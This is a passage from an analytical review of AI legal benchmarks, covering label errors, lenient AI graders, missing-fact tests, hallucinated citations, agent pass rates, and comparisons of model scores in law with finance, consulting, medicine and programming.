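
Such slow progress could mean that the remaining questions are hard, or that the answer key is wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests that involve decisions under written rules, cites earlier audits that found label errors in other well-known benchmarks. It also discusses a fault in LegalBench's answer parsing, the step in which software extracts the model's answer from its reply. Such a fault can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

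A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every question is yes-or-no and that 10% of the labels are wrong. A model that gives the legally correct answer with probability *a* then scores:

0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*

Working backwards from the scores gives two very different pictures of the same progress:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 84.3% | 88.6% |
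| Real error rate if every label is right | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| Real error rate if 10% of labels are wrong | 7.1% | 1.8% |

If all the labels are right, the best model still gets about one question in nine wrong, but if a tenth of them are wrong, it has nearly solved the test. The 10% is an assumption, and the scores alone can't show which case is closer to the truth. Lawyers could find out by rechecking the questions where the best models all give the same answer and that answer differs from the key. LegalBench has also been public since 2023, so models may have memorised some of it, as with SARA.

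Vals AI calls the overall *LegalBench* score "largely saturated" and thinks the scores by type of reasoning are more useful. The best models score about 92% on issue-spotting and on legal conclusions, but no model scores above 84% on rhetorical analysis. Rhetorical tasks are hard and their labels are the most debatable, so either could explain the lower scores.

Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, labelled sentences from 28 decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court by the kind of argument they make about a statute. An argument can rely on the law's wording, its other provisions, the legislature's intent or the purpose of the rules. Four models then labelled the same sentences. Their average F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sentences that were right with the share of true ones that were found, ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100.

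Arguments from wording were usually the easiest for models to recognise, and arguments from other provisions the hardest. In one decision, the court interprets section 37 of the electoral act, using section 46 as context. One sentence quotes the word "redetermination" from section 46, and it looks like an argument about wording unless it is read with the sentence before it. A model has to work out which provision the court is interpreting before it can label the argument. Ringe also notes that lawyers have never agreed on precise definitions of the four kinds of argument, so no model should be expected to score perfectly.

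### Multiple choice and ambiguity

*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 8,385 multiple-choice questions from recent Chinese legal exams and court cases. Six legal professionals averaged 88%, while the best of 12 models, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 64%. The researchers conclude that models reproduce the form of legal text well but do much worse when they face ambiguity or conflicting values.

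The scores only partly support this conclusion:

| Area | Legal professionals | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the law | 89.1 | 45.9 | 43 |
| Legal reasoning | 89.1 | 61.2 | 28 |
| Judicial practice | 86.7 | 62.4 | 24 |
| Understanding the law | 89.1 | 67.4 | 22 |
| Law and society | 87.4 | 72.4 | 15 |
| Legal ethics | 85.2 | 70.8 | 14 |

The model came closest to the professionals on ethics and on law and society, where value judgments should matter most, and was furthest behind them on applying the law.

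The question design may explain part of this. A language model generated the questions on ethics and social effects, and reviewers scored every question partly on whether it had a single right answer. A question about whether an uncle is a "close relative" would fail that check. So the test can show whether a model picks the examiners' preferred answer, but it leaves out cases that are ambiguous even to experts. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and most were small.

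A test with fixed answer options can still be hard for people. In Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-clause test, members of the public were right 32% of the time about the rapper's cancelled concert and 71% about a lawyer's contingency fee. The weakest of the six models, GLM 5.1, averaged 70% across the three disputes, and Claude Opus 4.6 got every answer right.

### Written answers and who marks them

Law professors have also judged free-form answers from models. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) had 16 American law professors write 40 questions about contract law, answer them, and then compare pairs of answers without knowing their source. A Reuters report, excerpted on beSpacific under the same title, describes the questions as typical of what first-year students ask in office hours. The AI answers came from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro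 and NotebookLM.

In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models do well only on questions with one correct answer. Sarath Sanga, a Yale law professor who worked on the study, told Scottish Legal News, in *Invitation to cheat*, that in law "two opposing arguments can both be good". The professors chose between two explanations without an answer key, and they chose the models' explanations more often.

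But the study measured how well the answers explained the law to students, which is only part of a lawyer's work. A student might ask when an offer expires, while a client asks whether a particular offer, which a supplier emailed on Friday and half withdrew by phone on Monday, has expired. To answer, a lawyer has to read the emails, ask what the supplier said on the phone, check the law of the right state, and consider what the supplier's lawyer will argue, none of which the study tested. Basic contract law is also probably one of the best-explained subjects in legal writing, so the models had plenty of material to learn from.

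Expert marking is expensive, so researchers increasingly use another model to do it. Nyarko and colleagues found that a separate model could stand in for their professors reliably enough to test more systems. Other studies are less encouraging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4o marked their answers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave much higher marks than the human examiners did, mostly because it gave very high scores for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic.

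GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones can be lenient too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human and AI marking of essays for the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners gave one essay 0, 3 and 4 points, while three AI graders gave it 4, 4 and 5.5. Two of the human examiners thought the candidate had reasoned well but reached the wrong conclusion. The AI graders treated that conclusion as close enough to the official answer. The human marks also varied widely, so an AI grader that disagrees with one examiner isn't necessarily wrong.

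Most of the larger tests now use a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write for each question, and an AI grader decides whether the answer meets each one. Grades therefore depend less on a general impression of quality, but the grader still has to decide what counts as meeting a criterion.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

In an exam, the examiner has already picked out the facts that matter, but clients often leave out important facts because they don't know which ones matter. *GRACE* (2026), a test on Canadian law, includes scenarios that omit a fact needed to apply the relevant act. Its instructions for writing the questions forbid any hint that something is missing, so instead of being asked "What critical fact is missing?", the model has to "determine whether the Minister's direction is valid and enforceable against Arthur".

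Models tend to fill gaps in legal texts themselves. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a legal conclusion follows from a text, contradicts it or is left open by it. For every model and method, the most common error was to treat an open question as settled. Formal solvers made the opposite mistake, often calling a conclusion open because nobody had written down an obvious assumption. Human labellers also disagreed most often about whether a conclusion followed or was open, so part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled which assumptions a legal reader may make.

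*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a much larger test, SG-LegalClarify. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, built it with IMDA, a Singapore government agency. Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions on Singapore law and left at least one necessary fact out of 760 of them. Each of these 760 also has a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios.

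In one example, a driver asks what the penalty is for speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points. The model can ask a simulated user for these facts. Three AI graders, which the researchers chose by comparing them with human experts, then check the answer against the rubric.

The 19 models got these results:

| | Without web search | With web search |
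|---|---|---|
| Best model, required criteria met | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| Average model, required criteria met | 53.8% | 63.0% |

Without search, the models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the 760 scenarios that lacked facts, and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the 1,100 complete ones. That is roughly 300 of each mistake per model. Telling a model to ask more questions would probably reduce one mistake and increase the other, as happened when researchers warned Claude about nested exceptions in the spacecraft rules.

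When models did ask questions, they asked on average about only 39% of the facts that the lawyers considered relevant. Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time, a wrong one 32.1% of the time, and no conclusion 12.3% of the time.

The models' weak knowledge of the rules probably explains many of these wrong conclusions. With search, they met 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the correct rule. Singapore's law grew out of English common law but has its own statutes, so a model can give an answer that would be right in England but wrong in Singapore.

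A model also has to tell a missing fact from an unsettled rule, because more facts can't settle the meaning of an open-textured word. Suppose Ana writes to a chatbot, "I earn 1,900 a month and live with my uncle. Do I get the housing payment?" The chatbot should ask how old the uncle is. If he is 68, further questions about him may not help, and the chatbot should explain that the law leaves "close relative" open.

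### Helping people who can't afford a lawyer

Someone like Ana might use a chatbot because she has no lawyer. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The study found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, and that legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests.

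Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first point of contact for such people. Legal-aid experts helped write 252 scenarios involving the law of six states, including California, Texas and New York. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the model under test could search the web and ask questions. An automated grader then applied the experts' rubrics.

Models met between 78% and 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific service, such as a local legal-aid office or a court's self-help centre. Twenty-one of the 23 systems included a national directory in at least 70% of their answers. The experts warned that someone using such a directory may still have to work out which listed programme covers their area.

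Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest overall with 76.4%, but its lead of about two points over Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Wonder Full is within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, Vals AI's threshold for a dependable first contact.

These results suggest that models have learned much more about what the law provides than about who can help in a particular county. Information about local services changes often and appears on few web pages. A chatbot provider could partly fix this by connecting the model to an up-to-date list of services, which would cost far less than training a better model. The test doesn't measure whether anyone would have got a lawyer or kept their home, and a simulated user is probably clearer and more patient than a person facing eviction.

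### Finishing a lawyer's assignment

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026, tests agents, which are models that work in many steps and use tools to read files, run code and edit documents. Each task has an instruction, a file of client documents and a piece of work that the agent must produce (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*).

*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a public example in which one company is buying another. The agent must read the target's contracts, find the clauses that restrict a sale of the company or a transfer of the contract, and write a report for the team handling the deal. If it misses one clause, the buyer may lose an important supplier the day after the purchase.

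On the Legal Agent Benchmark's main score, an agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion in the rubric. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came first but passed only 7.1% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. Harvey also reported that different models led in different practice areas, but the evidence for this is thin. If this set had 120 tasks, as later versions do, GPT-5.5 passed only two or three across all practice areas.

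Harvey also looked at how the agents worked. Agents that checked their draft and then changed it scored 1.5 points higher on average, and those that skipped review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large on a test where the best model scored 7.1%, but they are correlations, and stronger models may revise more often.

By November 2026, scores had risen considerably. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria but passed only 27.1% of tasks. Small chances of error add up across many criteria, just as a law of 100 nearly perfect provisions probably contains a gap. An agent that meets each of 35 criteria independently with probability 0.963 meets all of them only about 27% of the time. At 99% per criterion, it would pass about 70% of the time. Real tasks vary in length, and one misunderstanding can cause several failures, but the calculation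 shows why small improvements in accuracy can raise the pass rate a lot.

Under the strict standard, a single criterion that can't be met also makes a whole task impossible to pass. When Harvey revised the private tasks, it removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass. Part of the rise since May may therefore come from fixing the test.

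Whether all-or-nothing marking is fair depends on whether the person using the report knows what it omits. A senior lawyer who knows that one contract is missing can add it in minutes. But if she doesn't know whether anything is missing, she has to read all the contracts again to find out, which is most of the work she wanted the agent to do.

A rubric also lists what the experts wanted to see, so it can miss things that an agent made up. Harvey's studies with lawyers found that these hallucinations strongly affected which outputs lawyers preferred. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore checks each piece of work against the client documents and gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination (a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance).

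Several models appear in both rankings:

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra rarely hallucinates and scores about the same on both companies' tests. Wonder Full, Qwen 4 Max and Grok 4.7 pass about half as many tasks under the stricter rule. The hallucination check probably explains much of the drop, but the two companies also use different graders and tools, and Claude Fable 5.2 does slightly better under the stricter rule despite its many hallucinations. The effect of the check is clearest for Muse Spark 1.3, which met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the leading models that Artificial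 Analysis lists, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and passed only 8.9% of tasks.

OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 scored highest under the stricter rule, with 20.8% compared with 15.0% for the plain GPT-6.2 Astra. It met 94.4% of the criteria and averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task.

### Fabricated citations

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case or provision that doesn't exist, or that doesn't say what the writer claims.

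Legal research companies responded to episodes like *Mata v. Avianca* by building tools that search a database of real cases before the model writes. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested the leading tools. Legal experts graded the answers by hand as correct, incomplete or hallucinated. Another expert regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 41 (85.4%). According to Guha and colleagues, a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, although the company had advertised it as avoiding hallucinations. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%.

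Both figures may be accurate, since a company's customers probably ask easier questions than researchers who are looking for weaknesses. Guha and colleagues point out that nobody can check this without seeing the company's questions. Even at a 10% error rate, a lawyer who asks ten questions should expect about one faulty answer and won't know which one.

Those rates describe tools from 2024. In Vals AI's October 2025 test of legal research, AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 of 200 questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. But sources remained a weakness on some questions. For one that required the law of all 50 states, the AI product Alexi didn't try to find each state's own law and gave an incomplete summary of a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers answered completely and correctly, but relied on a handful of public sources instead of authoritative ones.

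The hallucination rates from Harvey's benchmark are newer, but the agents there mostly work from the client's documents. A low rate shows that a model reports those documents faithfully, not how often it would cite the wrong case when it has to find the law itself. The weak rule recall on SG-LegalClarify suggests that this is still a problem in late 2026, at least outside the largest legal systems.

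Citations are also easy to test badly. In one filter that *LexAgentHallu* (2026) uses to select legal questions and answers, the reviewer gives full marks for a citation in standard form and is told not to judge its accuracy. This is reasonable for a first sort, but models have always been good at formatting citations.

Courts keep finding fabricated citations. In an article submitted in 2025, Guha and colleagues counted more than 120 documented cases involving invented citations or law. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public list had passed 500 cases by November 2025, including filings by people who represented themselves.

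These counts are a poor guide to how accurate models are, because they also depend on how many people use the models. If the error rate halves while four times as many people use models to write briefs, the number of fabricated citations doubles. Courts also record only the fabrications that a judge or an opponent notices. A real case with an invented holding is harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist, so the share that goes undetected may grow as models improve.

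### Results by kind of task

The best results for each kind of task use different scales, so the rows can't be ranked against one another:

| Kind of task | Best result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a label (LegalBench) | 88.6% correct | Misreading what part a passage plays in an argument |
| Multiple choice on Chinese law (LexGenius, models from 2025 or earlier) | 64% correct, against 88% for legal professionals | Applying the law to the facts |
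| Short written answers on contract law (Nyarko and colleagues) | Professors preferred the AI answer 75% of the time | An occasional misleading explanation |
| Singapore law, with facts missing from some questions (SG-LegalClarify) | 77.8% of required criteria, with web search | Answering without asking, or using the wrong local rule |
| First contact for civil legal problems (Vals AI and NextLadder) | 76.4% of criteria | Naming a national directory instead of a local service |
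| Legal research (Vals AI, 2025) | AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions | Incomplete or weak sources |
| A lawyer's full assignment (Harvey's benchmark) | 27.1% of tasks, or 20.8% with the hallucination check | Missing one requirement of many, or inventing a fact |

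## The same models tested on law and on other subjects

Agents rarely finish a legal assignment without a mistake, but that shows law is harder for them only if the same agents do better on comparable work in other fields. A few benchmarks test the same model on law and other subjects with the same scoring method, and their results are mixed. Law was among the weakest subjects on a multiple-choice exam. On written advice, models score about the same in law as in finance. On single written tasks, they score lower in law than in consulting and banking but higher than in medicine. When agents work through a project's files, law is their best subject or close to it. Models score much higher on some programming tests, but those tests use such a different standard that the size of the gap means little.

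### Multiple choice in 14 subjects

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, most with ten possible answers. It is a harder version of an older test, MMLU, which had four. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, reported these percentages for the strongest models of the time:

| Model | All 14 subjects | Psychology | Mathematics | History | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
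| GPT-4o | 72.6 | 79.2 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.0 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 48.7 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.5 | 76.3 | 69.6 | 61.4 | 48.4 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.7 | 78.3 | 62.8 | 67.7 | 35.9 | 51.2 |

Law and engineering were consistently among the lowest-scoring of the 14 subjects. These models are now old, and law's rank may have changed. In Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* ranking of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 92.38%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so high. That figure is the average of the 14 subject scores, so it can be high even if one subject score is low. If Fable 5.1 averaged 93% on the other 13 subjects, its law score would be 84%, and if it averaged 94%, its law score would be 71%.

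Wrong answer keys may also partly explain the low scores in law. All 1,101 law questions came from the old MMLU, while 888 of the 1,299 physics questions and 902 of the 969 engineering questions were new. Wang and colleagues first removed every old question that more than four of eight small models answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key tends to survive that filter, because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. Experts later found 350 wrong answers among the old questions, and they probably missed some.

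The age of the questions can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues show that the history questions were all old too, yet GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on them than on law. The filter removed 57% of the history questions as too easy, compared with 35% in law, 27% in physics and 16% in mathematics. The original law questions were therefore harder for the small models than the history questions but easier than the physics questions.

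The extra answer options may have hurt law more than other subjects. GPT-4 Turbo wrote six more wrong answers for most questions. In physics, a new wrong answer can be a different number, but in law it is usually another rule or argument, which a good lawyer might be able to defend. Reviewers removed options that turned out to be correct, but this depended on their own judgment. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the low law scores to longer, more complex questions that need deeper legal reasoning.

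MMLU's law questions have little bearing on whether statutes suit language models. Most are practice questions for the American bar exam, and the model has to answer them from memory, without a statute to read.

### Written advice on law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what clients ask. For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 600 finance questions and 500 law questions, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, and the negative ones penalise faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. In late 2025 the best scores were 0.51 for finance and 0.50 for law, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of each set.

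A year later the two fields were still almost level. Scale Labs, which runs the ranking, lists these scores out of 100 for models tested on both:

| Model | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 55.0 | 57.1 |

The margin of error for the first two models is about 1.7 points per score, so neither does clearly better in one field than the other. The comparison is fairer than most because both fields use the same kind of rubric and the same AI grader. However, 74% of the finance questions assume an expert user, compared with 53% of the law questions, so the law questions may be a little easier.

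In PRBench's law ranking, Scale Labs gives GPT-6.2 Astra 43.1 and the much older o3 48.6, although Astra came close to the top of Harvey's benchmark and rarely invented facts there. Astra is unlikely to know less law than o3. The rubrics may reward answers that cover many points, or the grader, o4-mini, may be too weak to judge newer models fairly. Ranking models by their PRBench scores is therefore risky. Comparing one model's law score with its finance score is safer, since a quirk of style should affect both in much the same way.

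### Four jobs under one scoring method

Mercor recruits professionals to write tasks for testing and training AI. Its paper *The AI Productivity Index* describes APEX-1, a benchmark with 100 hidden tasks for each of four jobs: lawyer at a large firm, management consultant, investment banker and primary care doctor. Each model attempts every task eight times, and another model marks the answers against a rubric. The score is the average share of criteria met.

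In December 2025 law had by far the highest scores, according to Mercor (2025). By late 2026 its lead had gone:

| Job | Best score, December 2025 | Best score, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 77.9 | 79.7 | 78.5 |
| Medicine | 65.5 | 76.8 | about 75.3 |
| Consulting | 64.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Banking | 63.0 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The last column shows one model's scores on all four jobs. The model's medicine score is calculated from its overall average of 81.1%, which appears in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

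Within a year of the December figures, the results no longer supported the claim that law suits language models. The best law score rose by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Gemini 4 Argon's overall score has a margin of error of 2 points on 400 tasks, so the margin for one job with 100 tasks is roughly 4 points.

The stall has at least two possible explanations. The legal criteria that models still miss may be unusually hard or badly written, as may be true of LegalBench. Or developers may have trained their models more on the other fields. Mercor sells developers training tasks written by the same network of experts, so a field's score could rise partly because developers bought more tasks for it.

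Mercor's other test, APEX-Agents, gives agents a simulated project with its files and office software. According to *APEX-Agents* (2026), the test has 160 tasks for each of three jobs. In January 2026, the highest share of tasks any agent completed on a single attempt was 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting. At that sample size, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order of the three jobs means little.

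Later results show a larger gap. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranks models by job using the share of criteria met, which gives higher numbers than the share of tasks completed. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% in law and 67.3% in consulting. Claude Fable 5 scored 67.4% in law but 53.2% in banking, perhaps because bankers build spreadsheets in which one wrong figure makes the figures that depend on it wrong too. The newer Gemini 4 Carbon reached 84.2% across all three jobs, so the order may have changed again, as it did on APEX-1.

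### Comparing models with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) compares models with human experts on tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the first models tested, and the graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time.

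Unlike rubrics, this method keeps the comparison fair when a legal task is unusually hard, because the task is hard for the human lawyer too. However, the result also depends on how good that lawyer was.

GDPval's graded set has only five tasks per occupation, too few to show how lawyers' work compares with other jobs. If a model reliably wins some tasks and loses others, a 50% win rate on five tasks has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. The model's win rate on lawyers' tasks could be 20 points above or below its win rate on accountants' tasks by chance.

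Broader patterns across the 44 occupations are more reliable. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat humans at software development. The models appeared to do worse in jobs that require building relationships, working out what a client really wants or making judgment calls. Legal practice involves all three, but also reading and drafting documents, which resembles the work the models did well.

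The type of file mattered too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain-text tasks, compared with 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. An occupation whose work is delivered as plain text could therefore look harder than one that produces slides, but file type also depends on occupation, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

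Scores have since risen a lot. Mercor reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3% on 213 of the public tasks and 75.8% on a version that adds 132 new tasks. The original tasks also came with clear instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to infer the missing context. Models had similar trouble with missing facts on SG-LegalClarify, the Singapore test.

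### Law and programming

In SWE-Bench Pro V2, agents make changes to real open-source software, and automated tests check whether the changes work. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks and 98.0% of the hardest ones. On Harvey's legal benchmark, the best agent in Mercor's run passed 27.4% of the tasks.

The gap looks enormous, but much of it comes from how each test defines success. These are the scores of one model, Gemini 4 Argon:

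| Test | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (programming) | Changes that pass automated tests | 99.2 |
| APEX-1, consulting | Share of criteria met | 87.0 |
| APEX-1, law | Share of criteria met | 78.5 |
| PRBench, law | Weighted criteria, with penalties for faults | 49.4 |
| Harvey's benchmark (law) | Tasks that meet every criterion | 27.4 |

The model's three law scores are up to 51 points apart. On APEX-1, which scores law and consulting the same way, the two subjects are only 8.5 points apart. The gap between 99 and 27 is therefore mostly due to different scoring methods.

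Programming scores also fall when the work is judged more as a senior lawyer would judge a report. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, which depends on its scope and style as well as on whether it works. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score in Mercor's ranking, 54.6%. It passed 98.2% of SWE-bench Verified, an older test that relies on running the code. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs from scratch, it scored 20%, so scores on programming tests vary as widely as scores on legal ones.

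These results partly support the compiler argument, that models became good at programming because software could check their work. Scores are highest on tests that models pass by writing code that runs correctly. But consulting has no compiler either, and its best score on APEX-1 rose by 23 points in a year while the best law score hardly changed. Some consulting tasks involve calculations that software can check, so the comparison is imperfect, but the lack of a compiler can't be the only reason for law's slow progress.

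### What a gap between two fields can mean

Even under the same scoring method, a model's scores in law and another field can differ for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the length of the rubrics. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) reports that medical cases in the first version of APEX had about 36 criteria on average and legal cases about 28. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 28 in a legal case 24% of the time but all 36 in a medical case only 16% of the time, so an all-or-nothing score would make medicine look harder. Scoring the average share of criteria met avoids this problem, but experts in one field may still list more easy criteria than experts in another.

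Experts also disagree more in some fields than in others. Suppose two lawyers agree on 80% of legal questions and two engineers agree on 95% of engineering questions. If one expert in each field writes the answer key, the other will score 80% in law and 95% in engineering. A model exactly as good as these experts would also look 15 points worse at law. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time and PRBench's experts about 80%, but both figures combine several fields. To see how much of a gap comes from disagreement, researchers would have to report agreement for each field separately or score people on the same test.

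Test designers also remove easy questions, which may hide a real advantage for law. The MMLU-Pro filter removed 623 law questions that small models could already answer. PRBench's hard sets contain the questions on which models scored lowest, and PRBench discouraged exam-style questions from the start. Schauer's argument about easy cases suggests that ordinary legal work may contain more clear cases than other work does. If so, these choices would remove much of the evidence of law's advantage.

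A fairer test would have both the models and professionals answer a random sample of the questions that lawyers, doctors and accountants deal with in a normal week. GDPval comes closest to this, but it would need far more than five graded tasks per occupation.
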